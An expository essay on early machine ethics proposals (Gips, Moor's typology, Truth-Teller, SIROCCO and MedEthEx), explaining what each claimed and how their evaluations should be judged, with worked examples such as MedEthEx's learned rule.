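# Early machine ethics proposals: what they claimed and how to judge them

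## What machine ethics set out to do and what a prototype can show

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines take moral considerations into account when they act or give advice. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with computers, such as copying software or storing private data. A machine ethicist asks, for example, what a driverless train should do when it cannot stop in time, and how to make it do that.

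Since about 1990, philosophers and computer scientists have built small programs and formal systems that represent moral reasoning. Some compare a new case with old ones, some learn a rule from examples, and others derive obligations in a logic or block a robot's movements. Their builders usually offered them as first steps or prototypes, but critics often judged them as finished answers to how a machine should act. Whether a criticism applies depends on what the builder claimed, so we need to distinguish the possible claims before we assess the systems.

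### Where the field came from

In 1990 the best-known rules for robots came from fiction. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. They also require it to obey humans where the first law allows, and to protect itself where the first two allow. James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, dismissed these as "laws for slaves" in *Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991), which he presented at a workshop in Florida. He wanted to know which theories of human ethics a programmer could use instead, and complained that philosophers had discussed such theories for centuries without giving enough detail to implement one. He had heard of only one working program, which two colleagues described at the same workshop. He called his own paper speculative and hoped that others would start building.

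It took about another decade for a field with its own meetings to form. In 2002 a conference in Baden-Baden added a workshop on ethical decision making in humans and artificial intelligence. In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson organised a symposium under the name "machine ethics" for the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers, including ones on a household robot that runs on utilitarian calculation, a logic of obligation for robots, and lessons from two computer models of ethical reasoning, as well as a critique of the whole enterprise.

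The magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* followed in 2006 with a special issue of eight articles, which contained two quite different views of the task. In their *Guest Editors' Introduction*, Anderson and Anderson (2006) wrote that experts in ethics were moving towards consensus and that the task was to codify their insights. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, observed that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks but that "there's no clear task specification for moral behavior", and said that the field would have to develop its own criteria and tests. A programmer can check a program against answers supplied by ethicists if the Andersons are right. But if Allen and his co-authors are right, somebody must first settle what would count as a correct answer, and a high score against any particular set of answers means less than it seems to.

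### Why anyone would build such a thing

Researchers most often cite preventing harm as their motive. Allen and colleagues pointed to driverless trains, then running in London, Paris and Copenhagen, which could one day face a choice between hitting five workers and hitting one. In *Machine Ethics*, a 2011 essay collection, Anderson and Anderson used a simpler example, a robot that sets and gives reminders. In the maker's demonstration video, the robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, tells her to show the empty pillbox and lectures her on the importance of taking it. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing indicates that the woman knows. Although the robot can do very little, it raises questions of paternalism and privacy that its designers seem not to have considered.

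Another motive has nothing to do with deploying anything. Gips quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that a person does not really understand something until he can teach it to a computer. Gips's own treatment of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge an act by its results, shows what Knuth meant. A consequentialist robot needs a description of the situation, a list of possible actions, a prediction of what each would bring about, and a way of scoring the outcome. Gips wrote the score as

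Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is the amount of good that befalls person i and wᵢ is the weight that person carries. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives himself 0. A utilitarian gives everybody the same weight, and someone who worries about justice might give more to those who are badly off. To run the formula at all, a programmer must also decide what p measures (pleasure, happiness, well-being), how to compare it between people, and who gets an i in the first place. Gips asked about fetuses, whales and robots. A philosopher can leave these choices open for a whole book, and a programmer cannot.

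Other researchers want a model of how people actually reason. Gips wondered whether a programmer should follow Mother Teresa around, ask her to explain her actions, and put the answers into an expert system. Allen and colleagues expected some philosophers to object that this confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. They replied that it is too early to rule psychology out, since emotional reactions may be part of normal moral development. Modeling human judgment and preventing harm require different tests. A good model of human judgment has to reproduce human inconsistency and bias, which an engineer who wants to prevent harm would try to remove.

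### Kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, supplied much of the field's vocabulary. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) describes four kinds of agent. An ethical impact agent is a machine whose behaviour has moral consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. A cash machine, for example, hands out the right amount and checks that the account holds the money. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and reasons with them in a variety of situations, including those where principles conflict. Moor had to turn to fiction for an example, Asimov's robots, which consult their laws before they act. A full ethical agent also makes moral judgments, but it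 has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will as well. The standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ones might never exist and implicit ones already did. Anderson and Anderson report that he compared such an agent to a chess program, which represents the position and the legal moves and rates each move by how well it serves checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would likewise represent a situation and the available actions, and rate each action by an ethical theory.

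Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be a matter of degree. A neural network that has learned to classify cases without any stated principle, for example, is hard to place. Susan Anderson cares most about justification. She thinks people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can cite, in understandable language, a principle that it used. The typology is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act. But the typology classifies machines by how they arrive at their behaviour, not by how good the behaviour is, so an explicit ethical agent may behave far worse than a cash machine that never makes a mistake.

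### Principles, examples and four moral theories

A builder can work top-down or bottom-up. Top-down design derives behaviour from stated moral principles. Colin Allen said in an interview with the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) that for him this began as the technical question of whether a computer could compute the theories of Kant or Bentham. In bottom-up design, the system learns from examples of judgments or from reward for good conduct.

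Each route has a known weakness. Principles sometimes recommend incompatible actions or none, and Allen and colleagues add that an action's consequences continue without limit, so no computer could apply a theory that counts them all. They were no more optimistic about training, because a normal upbringing does not reliably produce moral human beings. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, also from 2009, Wallach judged the learning algorithms of the time well short of a young child's abilities and expected a working system to combine both routes with something like emotional and social skill. The choice of route also affects the test, and *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) accordingly pairs different strategies with different criteria for success. An evaluator can check a rule-based program against its rules, but has to test a trained program on held-out cases, which are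 cases not used in training.

Four positions in moral philosophy recur in early machine ethics proposals. Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Under Kantian ethics, an agent should act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that it could will as a universal law. Making a promise with the intention of breaking it fails this test, because if everyone did that, nobody would believe promises. W. D. Ross's theory lists several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. Particularists deny that principles settle cases, since a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may be irrelevant in another.

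Ross gave programmers no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger. Susan Anderson proposed to derive one by generalising from intuitions about particular cases. The particularist Jonathan Dancy thinks the search for a procedure is misguided. In an exchange below Allen's online essay *The Future of Moral Machines*, he pointed out that there are no general criteria for negligence, yet people competent with the concept can tell case by case whether someone was negligent. He thought engineers should forget about principles and aim for a machine that picks the fitting response. Allen replied that a consideration such as overall welfare still works as a rule of thumb, something that mattered in one case and might matter in another.

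### Four things a proposal can claim to be

A proposal's status is what its author presents it as, and an author can make a very small or a very large claim for the same code. Its scope is the range of situations, actions and moral considerations for which the author means it to give answers, and this can vary just as much.

An illustration is a worked model meant to clarify or test an idea, with no claim that it can guide real decisions. Other sciences rely on such models and call the simplest ones toy models. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, gives Boyle's law in physics, the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, and Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as standard examples, and notes that they do not accurately represent what they model. Schelling put two kinds of counter on a board and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its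 own kind. Sharply divided neighbourhoods appeared even when each counter was content to be in a local minority, and the fact that real families are more complicated than counters does not refute the model.

Philosophers of science disagree somewhat about what such a model achieves. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, hold that its purpose is understanding. They separate embedded toy models, which simplify an established theory, from autonomous ones, which are not based on such a theory, and they argue that some important autonomous models show how a phenomenon could possibly come about. A toy moral reasoner surely belongs with the autonomous models, since no moral theory has the standing that mechanics has in physics. *Probing Possibilities* similarly holds that a model that explores possibilities should not be judged mainly by its fit with a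 particular real system. An illustration therefore succeeds if it runs as described and clarifies a possibility or consequence that was unclear before. It fails if the interesting behaviour comes from an accident of the coding, or if the program does not implement the idea it is named after, as when a "Kantian" program gets its answers by adding up benefits.

On some accounts, a program can be open to factual objections even if it is called a toy. *Talk about toy models* holds that a toy model can serve important purposes without representing anything. *It's not a game* argues instead that a toy model, properly interpreted, is an accurate representation that trades precision for generality. If that is right, a toy model of moral reasoning still implies a rough general claim about moral reasoning, which can be false.

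A proof of concept is a working system offered as evidence that a method can succeed at least once, under stated limits. Wallach quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who told roboticists that their thought experiments, unlike those of philosophers, have to work in a real machine, and added, "'Proof of concept' is usually all you strive for." Because this is an existence claim, one real success establishes it, and failures on cases outside the stated limits do not refute it. Even a failed attempt shows only that this attempt failed. A critic therefore has to challenge the success itself. The critic could argue, for example, that nobody can reproduce it, that the test cases were the same as the training cases, or that a person made the moral judgments while preparing the input and the program merely returned them.

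Calling a system a usable tool means claiming that people can rely on it for a certain job, and one success is no longer enough to support that. Moor wanted evidence gathered area by area. It could come from comparing the machine's decisions with human ones, but he thought the machine's justifications were better evidence, because humans disagree so much about the decisions. He did not ask for perfection, so a robot that lacks common sense might still distribute aid well enough after a hurricane, particularly where the human alternative had been incompetent, as he thought the relief effort after Katrina was. A tool succeeds if its intended users do better with it than with whatever they would otherwise have used. It fails if it shows a pattern of errors too frequent or too serious for the job, or if ordinary users cannot supply the input it needs. Moor adds a condition that accuracy alone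 cannot meet, since a woman may justifiably prefer to choose her next meal herself even if a robot is perfectly competent to choose it.

A complete solution is a proposal meant to settle how a machine should act in every case it may meet, so a single counterexample refutes it. Asimov's laws are the usual target. Moor notes that the ban on letting humans come to harm might require a household robot to leave its owner and roam the world preventing harm, and Wallach asks what the robot should do when two people give it conflicting orders. Few builders of actual systems have claimed anything so strong. Susan Anderson advised against expecting a complete theory at this stage and thought one unnecessary for machines that work in limited domains, as long as their makers keep them out of domains where the right answer is disputed.

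Authors do not always make the same kind of claim for their work. The Andersons described the essays in their 2011 collection as first steps. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes in its abstract a research programme that had aimed to show that "ethics in general" can be represented and computed. A prototype that works in one area of medicine is some evidence for that thesis but falls far short of establishing it. Critics can fairly challenge the general thesis, but their objections may not apply to the prototype.

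### One program, judged four ways

In an invented example, a programmer writes a program for school counsellors who must decide whether to tell a parent something that a pupil said in confidence. The counsellor rates, from 0 to 3, the harm that silence may cause (h) and the harm that breaking the confidence would do (c). The program recommends telling the parent if h − c is at least some threshold t, and staying silent otherwise. Three experienced counsellors agree on the right answer in eight cases, and the programmer picks t = 1 because it fits all eight. The counsellors also agree on twenty held-out cases, and the program gives their answer in seventeen of them.

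The prototype cannot work as a complete solution because its numerical inputs cannot represent some situations, such as a pupil asking a counsellor to lie to the police.

The prototype does rather well as a proof of concept for the claim that a rule learned from a handful of agreed cases can extend to new cases of the same sort. It matched the counsellors' choice in seventeen of the twenty cases, a real improvement on the eleven that a program would match by always recommending silence. But the result would not support the claim if the person who entered the numbers already knew the agreed answers and unintentionally chose numbers to match.

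A school that bought the program as a tool would have reason to complain. In one of the three cases it gets wrong, a diabetic girl has stopped taking her insulin and has begged the counsellor not to tell her parents. The counsellor enters 3 for the danger and 3 for the betrayal, the difference is 0, and the program recommends silence. No counsellor would accept that advice, even from a program that answered the other seventeen cases well. Small differences in scoring can also change the advice. If one counsellor scores a file as h = 2, c = 1 and a colleague scores it as h = 2, c = 2, they get opposite advice about the same child.

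The insulin case also makes the program a useful illustration. Lowering the threshold to 0 would give the right answer for the girl, but then the program would tell the parents in every tie, including a trivial secret with h = 1 and c = 1. No single threshold gets both cases right. The counsellors evidently treat a grave enough danger as decisive, however strong the reasons for keeping the confidence. This is easy to miss because "weigh the duty to prevent harm against the duty to keep a confidence" sounds like one instruction, and subtraction is a natural way to program it.

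## Truth-Teller and SIROCCO: comparing cases without giving a verdict

Casuistry is reasoning about a moral problem by comparing it with similar past cases and asking what is different this time. In case-based reasoning, the computer version, a program stores past cases and uses those that resemble a new problem to work on it. In the 1990s Bruce McLaren, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, and Kevin Ashley, who had already modeled how lawyers argue from precedent, built two such programs for ethics. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. SIROCCO takes a problem in engineering ethics and retrieves relevant past decisions and provisions of a professional code. Neither recommends an action, unlike MedEthEx, a medical program that other researchers built some years later.

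In *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, McLaren and Ashley (1995) took as their long-term model a procedure from medical ethics by the ethicist Carson Strong. The reasoner lists the relevant principles and the available options, finds for each option a paradigm case in which it would be justified, and works out which paradigm the problem most resembles. Truth-Teller carries out only the comparison step, on two cases that somebody else has picked.

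### How Truth-Teller compares two cases

The program cannot read a story, so a person first has to turn it into a network of symbols that names the potential truth-teller, whoever would hear the truth, and anyone else affected. The network also records how these people are related (the program has about 80 types of relationship, such as family or seller and customer), what the truth-teller could do, and the reasons for doing it. Every reason falls under fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm, four headings that McLaren and Ashley based on Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. Each reason also has labels for how critical the consequences are, whether it is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle backs it.

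McLaren and Ashley trace one comparison in full. Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to admit that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction his client needs. Terry, a Little League coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

Truth-Teller first pairs up the reasons in the two cases, a step called alignment. Victor's client has a right to know about the inexperience, and the players on other teams are entitled to a game played by the rules. These reasons have little in common on the surface, but the program pairs them because both fall under fairness. Terry could also set the children an example of honesty, which the program marks as a difference because nothing in Victor's case corresponds to it.

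In the qualification phase, the program works out how strong each reason is. It labels fairness "high trust" and "high duty" in Victor's case because he is the client's professional adviser, but only average on both in Terry's, because a coach owes opposing players less. One reason is stronger than another if it is more critical, or if it is ahead on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and behind on none, so Victor's fairness reason is stronger than Terry's. If two reasons are equally critical but one is ahead on trust and the other on altruism, neither is stronger. Unlike the counsellor's formula, the program can compare reasons without converting everything to a single number.

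The marshaling phase selects what to mention. It assigns the pair of cases to one of five types, depending on whether they share reasons for both options, for one or for neither, and on how critical the consequences are. The interpretation phase then produces English text. For Victor and Terry, the text first describes what the dilemmas share, then gives reasons why each man has the stronger basis for telling the truth. Victor's is stronger because his client trusts him. Terry's is stronger because he would set an example to children, because the competitive advantage he would protect by keeping quiet is probably small, because principles back all his reasons for honesty, and because those reasons are all altruistic, whereas Victor might confess partly to earn goodwill.

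The program treats some pairs differently. Josh meets a man he recognises as a wanted murderer. The man has killed two of his three former wives and asks Josh where the third lives. When Truth-Teller compares Josh with Victor, the output starts with the difference that a life is at stake only in Josh's case and describes the dilemmas as difficult to compare. It then lists the reasons in each case, with no argument about which man has more reason to be truthful.

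### What five ethicists thought of the comparisons

McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade the program's output. In the main experiment, the ethicists read twenty of the program's comparisons, each of a randomly selected pair of cases, mixed with two written by a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. They knew that a program had written some of the texts, but not which ones or how many. They graded each text from 1 to 10 for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context, as they would an undergraduate's short answer. In another experiment, they gave one set of grades to a group of five comparisons that all involved Victor.

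| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty by Truth-Teller | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Five by Truth-Teller, all about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The gap between the program's scores and the human scores depends heavily on one excellent human text, which averaged 9, 8.8 and 8.8 on the three measures. The other human text must therefore have averaged about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's comparisons scored higher than that on all three. McLaren and Ashley concluded that the program makes mostly reasonable comparisons, but not as good as those of humans. They called the evaluation formative, meaning it was meant to guide the next version, and acknowledged that two human texts were too few and covered different pairs of cases from the program's.

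The design has other weaknesses. Strong, whose procedure inspired the project, was one of the five graders, and he may have favored this style of analysis more than other ethicists would. The study also didn't compare Truth-Teller with a simpler program. A program that printed the encoded reasons for each case side by side might have scored 5 or even 6, and without that comparison we cannot tell how much the alignment and qualification phases contribute.

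The graders' comments are perhaps more informative than their scores. Several objected that the program never raises hypotheticals, such as whether Terry's choice would look different if Sammie were three years over age. They also disliked some of the abstract matches. One questioned the use of "producing benefit" to connect professional status with financial gain, a heading too broad to reveal much about either.

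### SIROCCO and principles defined by their use

Truth-Teller relies on someone to choose the cases, while SIROCCO finds them in an unusually good archive, the opinions of the Board of Ethical Review. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States set up the board in 1954 to explain how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. The board has seven licensed engineers, and NSPE now counts more than 650 opinions. In each one, the board describes the facts, cites provisions of the code and often earlier cases, and explains its conclusion.

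A provision such as "hold paramount the safety of the public" does not specify which risks count or what an engineer must do about them. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) argued that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define such a principle intensionally, by stating conditions that determine whether it applies. But the board defines it extensionally, through the instances it covers, by repeatedly linking it to particular facts. Similarly, a parent who cannot define "rude" can still teach a child the word by pointing out rude remarks. According to *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, McLaren and Ashley arrived at the hypothesis that the board defines principles this way after studying hundreds of opinions.

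Strictly, an extensional definition covers only the instances it lists, so it doesn't apply to a new case. SIROCCO deals with new cases by looking for similar stored ones. A person writes the new case as a chronology of events in a restricted vocabulary. The program finds stored cases that share many of those events, compares the best candidates more closely, and suggests the provisions and precedents that the board attached to the matching facts.

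Suppose a buyer hires an engineer to check the heating in a warehouse. She notices a cracked roof beam, and the buyer tells her to keep quiet about it because the sale is confidential. Suppose also that the archive contains an opinion about an engineer who found dangerous wiring in a block of flats and whose client demanded silence. In that opinion, the board linked the public-safety provision to three facts: the engineer knew of a danger, the client forbade disclosure, and the people at risk had not been told. The new case has the same three facts, so SIROCCO would retrieve the provision and the wiring case. A search engine that compares words might miss the connection, because one text is about a warehouse beam and the other is about wiring in flats. It could well rank a dispute over a fee for warehouse heating higher.

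SIROCCO comes quite close to what Jonathan Dancy recommended, a machine that responds to cases without a general criterion. But it still relies on some generalities, because the vocabulary people use to write its chronologies determines which features two cases can have in common.

### How well the retrievals matched the board's

McLaren tested SIROCCO by having it predict which provisions and past cases were relevant to new problems, then comparing its predictions with what the board had cited. If the board cited four provisions and the program suggested six, two of which matched, then a third of the program's suggestions were right and it found half of the provisions the board had cited. This scoring is strict, because a provision may be relevant even if the board did not mention it.

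In one comparison, an ablation experiment, McLaren removed SIROCCO's information about how the board had tied principles and cases to facts, then tested this reduced version against the full one. The full version predicted the relevant material better. It also outperformed a program that searches the full text of the opinions.

The ablation is the better of the two experiments. Both versions worked from cases that people had encoded, so the encoding alone cannot explain the difference between them. The full-text program worked from ordinary prose, while SIROCCO received a description from which a person had already removed the irrelevant detail. Some of SIROCCO's advantage over the full-text program may come from that person's work.

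Legal and ethical theorists had long held that principles shape decisions in particular cases and that those decisions in turn shape the principles. Ashley (2004), in *Capturing the Dialectic between Principles and Cases*, concluded that the experiment demonstrated this relationship. The experiment does show that the board's explanations contain information that helps predict what is relevant in later cases. But the board would also be predictable if it had simply fallen into the habit of citing the same provisions for the same sort of facts, whether or not anyone's understanding of the principle had developed.

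### McLaren's reasons for stopping short of a verdict

*Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren's article for the 2006 special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, lists three difficulties in getting a computer to reason about ethics. First, ethical principles are too abstract to apply by deduction, so the usual tools of logicians do not work. Second, philosophers have proposed many theories without agreeing on one, and a programmer cannot implement any of them without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. Third, ethical questions affect people deeply, and people's beliefs about them are, in the words of the 2011 reprint, "quite varied, not fully understood, and often inextricably intertwined with religious beliefs" (*Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011)).

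If McLaren is right, nobody could give a program the authority to announce the correct answer. He also thought the person who has to act is responsible for the decision, and he wanted his programs to give that person relevant information. He planned to base a tutoring program for ethics students on one of these programs. A verdict would be unhelpful there, because the students are supposed to reach their own.

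McLaren's point about deduction is too strong as a general claim. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) proposes a logical framework that evaluates utterances, including lies, under several classical moral theories. Once somebody has chosen a theory and described the situation in the right terms, a logic can derive a verdict. McLaren was more justified in doubting that the choice and the description can also be deduced.

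Withholding a verdict makes a program easier to evaluate. Colin Allen and his co-authors had complained that moral behaviour has no clear task specification, and McLaren found a narrower task that has one. SIROCCO's output can be checked against the board's citations. Ethicists who disagree about whether Victor should confess may still agree that his client's trust matters.

The counsellor's program failed the diabetic girl because it weighed the danger to her wrongly. A program like Truth-Teller could usefully point out that the danger is far more critical than in some other pupil's case, and leave the decision to the counsellor. But high grades for such comparisons would not show whether counsellors make better decisions after reading them. A researcher could test this by giving SIROCCO to half of a group of engineers and having a panel assess the decisions of both halves. McLaren's experiments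 instead assessed texts and retrieved material. They support his programs as proofs of concept for comparing and retrieving cases, but don't show how well the programs would work as tools.

The information the programs provide is not entirely neutral either. Wallach (2007) compared the two programs to a lawyer's research and stressed that neither makes recommendations, and *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) likewise describes them as avoiding moral judgments. That is true of the final decision, but Truth-Teller counts it in Terry's favour that his reasons for honesty are purely altruistic, while Victor also stands to gain goodwill. A utilitarian would disagree, because goodwill is a benefit and so another reason for Victor to speak. The comparison therefore relies on a disputed ethical position, which a user who thinks of the program as a research assistant may not notice.

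### The problem of hand-encoded cases

The most serious objection to both programs is that the person who encodes a case makes many of the moral judgments. For Truth-Teller, that person decides who is affected, which reasons exist and which actions they support. If the encoder had not thought of goodwill as a reason for Victor to be honest, Terry would apparently have lost two of his four advantages, since his reasons would no longer be distinctively principled or altruistic. Similarly, the comparison between Josh and Victor lists two reasons for Josh not to tell the murderer the truth and none for telling it. Kant, who in 1797 defended honesty as an unconditional duty, would have thought it omitted the most important reason.

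McLaren and Ashley's graders could catch some omissions, because each printed comparison begins with both stories in plain English and completeness was one of the grading criteria. But the score depends on both the encoder and the program, so it cannot show how much each contributed. For SIROCCO, McLaren and Ashley (1999) designed a limited language for describing cases and a web tool to help people use it consistently. They also tested how sensitive the initial phase of retrieval was to small variations in the description. These measures address the risk that two people would encode the same case differently. They help less when everyone overlooks a consideration or the language has no word for it.

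Language models now make another reply possible, since they can process the story directly. Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, built on McLaren's approach with a system meant to help professional ethics committees. A language model goes through an engineering case in three passes and extracts nine kinds of item, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints. Formal definitions restrict what it may put in each category, and a user reviews the results. In their worked example, a case from the same engineering board about using AI in design, the model extracted more than 130 items. The user changed five definitions, approved three new categories and adjusted one causal chain.

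This lets the encoder edit a draft instead of writing one, which saves a lot of labour. It is weaker evidence that the model can identify what matters morally in a situation, because the file for a decided case contains the board's analysis and conclusions as well as the facts. The model may find the relevant obligations already spelled out there. A committee with a new complaint has only the narrative, so the extraction would need to be tested on the narrative alone.

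## MedEthEx: a medical rule learned from four cases

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Chris Armen thought that a program could have the authority to announce the right answer to an ethical question if the question was narrow and ethicists already agreed on the answer. McLaren doubted that a program could ever have that authority. The team's program, MedEthEx (Medical Ethics Expert), advises a doctor or nurse whose patient has refused treatment. The team gave it the right answers to four of the eighteen possible cases.

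### Jeremy, a calculator for pleasure

The team started with a simpler program called Jeremy, described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). It implements Jeremy Bentham's version of utilitarianism, which defines well-being as pleasure minus displeasure. For each action and each person, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, which Jeremy converts to a number from −2 to 2, and one of three levels of likelihood, which it converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results for each action. This is in effect Gips's formula with equal weights for everyone.

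Suppose a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. For the one, the user enters "very displeasurable" and "very likely", which gives −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. For each of the five, the user enters "very pleasurable" and "very likely", which gives 1.6. Killing the patient therefore scores 8 − 1.6 = 6.4. Letting the five die scores −6.4, so Jeremy recommends the killing.

The team wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, cover every dilemma, be practical and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought Bentham's theory could meet the first three requirements but not the fourth, because it can permit killing one person to save five. So they rejected the theory, although they were satisfied with the program, Jeremy. They argued that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same data, since it does the arithmetic exactly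 and without favouritism. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, later described this early work as establishing that a program can compute the correct action under a well-known theory. Jeremy supports that claim, but it is a small one, because the user still has to predict how everybody will feel.

### From seven duties to one dilemma

The team then turned to W. D. Ross, who listed seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Ross separates doing good from avoiding harm, so a follower of his theory can hold that killing one person is worse than failing to save five. He leaves conflicts between duties to intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then excuse almost anything by calling the most convenient duty the strongest.

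MedEthEx draws on John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium for its decision procedure. In this method, a philosopher generalises from judgments about particular cases, tests the generalisation on further cases and revises it where it goes wrong. MedEthEx uses a computer program to do the generalising.

Seven duties were a lot to begin with, so the team used the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook of biomedical ethics: beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), justice and respect for autonomy. They also chose this field because they thought that bioethicists agree with one another more than other applied ethicists do, and that health workers usually have the information the program needs. They restricted the program to one dilemma, in which justice plays no part. A competent adult patient has refused the treatment a health worker recommended,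 and the health worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final.

The patient's reasons for refusing matter a great deal. His decision counts as fully autonomous only if he understands his situation and the consequences of refusing. He must also be free of outside constraints, such as family pressure or lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

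The program represents each of the two actions with three numbers. For nonmaleficence, an action gets +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm to the patient, +1 if it will prevent some harm, and −1 or −2 if it will let such harm happen. Beneficence uses the same scale for improvement in the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always gets −1. Accepting gets +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. Nobody in this dilemma forces treatment on the patient, so the program never uses −2 for autonomy.

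For both harm and benefit, accepting the patient's refusal has the opposite score to trying again to change the patient's mind. For example, if trying again would prevent severe harm, accepting would allow it. A case therefore depends only on how much harm is at stake (none, some or severe), how much benefit is at stake (none, some or a lot) and whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

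### The four training cases

The team took the correct answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from its own ethicist, whose views it thought reflected a consensus. The numbers in brackets are the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Patient | Right action | Scores for trying again | Scores for accepting | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
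| Will probably die of an infection; refuses antibiotics because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | (−4, −4, 3) |
| Has a virus that must run its course; refuses a drug for the symptoms because of a false rumour | Accept | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −2, 2) |
| Has incurable cancer; refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months because he is convinced the cancer is gone | Try again | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (2, 2, −2) |
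| Has a disfiguring growth on his face; refuses safe surgery because he is depressed | Try again | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) |

The last column gives the right action's scores minus the wrong action's, so a positive number means that a duty favours the right action. In the infection case, accepting is worse by 4 on both harm and benefit, and better by 3 on autonomy.

### How the program learned its rule

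MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit if–then rules. The learner receives positive and negative examples of a relation and looks for a rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In MedEthEx the relation is "supersedes", which holds when one action is ethically preferable to another. The four training cases are the positive examples, and swapping the two actions in each case produces four negative ones. The infection case, for instance, also supplies (4, 4, −3) as a negative example.

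Each clause of the learned rule sets a minimum for each of the three differences. The learner raises these minimums only as far as needed to exclude the negative examples. In the infection case the autonomy difference is 3, and in the negative examples it is −3, −2, 2 and 2. A minimum of 3 for autonomy therefore excludes all four, and the clause needs no restriction on harm or benefit. But this clause doesn't cover the other three patients, so the learner adds more clauses.

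With ΔN, ΔB and ΔA for the differences in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the finished rule prefers one action to another if at least one of these clauses is true (the names on the left are not in the original):

- Autonomy clause: ΔN ≥ −4 and ΔB ≥ −4 and ΔA ≥ 3
- Low-stakes clause: ΔN ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1
- Harm clause: ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔB ≥ −4 and ΔA ≥ −2
- Benefit clause: ΔN ≥ −4 and ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2

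A difference cannot be lower than −4, so a minimum of −4 has no effect. Within the eighteen cases, the autonomy clause requires the health worker to accept any fully autonomous refusal. Under the low-stakes clause, she must also accept a less autonomous refusal if no harm and at most some benefit is at stake. Under the other two, she must try again when the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient stands to suffer any preventable harm or lose a great deal of benefit.

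The rule recommends accepting the refusal in eleven cases. In nine of them the refusal is fully autonomous, and in the other two it is not, but little is at stake. In the remaining seven cases, the rule recommends trying again.

In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson give a case that was not among the four. A patient with long-standing religious objections to medicine refuses an antibiotic that would probably prevent complications, none of them severe. He understands the consequences. Accepting his refusal scores (−1, −1, 2), and trying again to persuade him scores (1, 1, −1). Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives (−2, −2, 3), which satisfies the autonomy clause, so the program recommends accepting the refusal.

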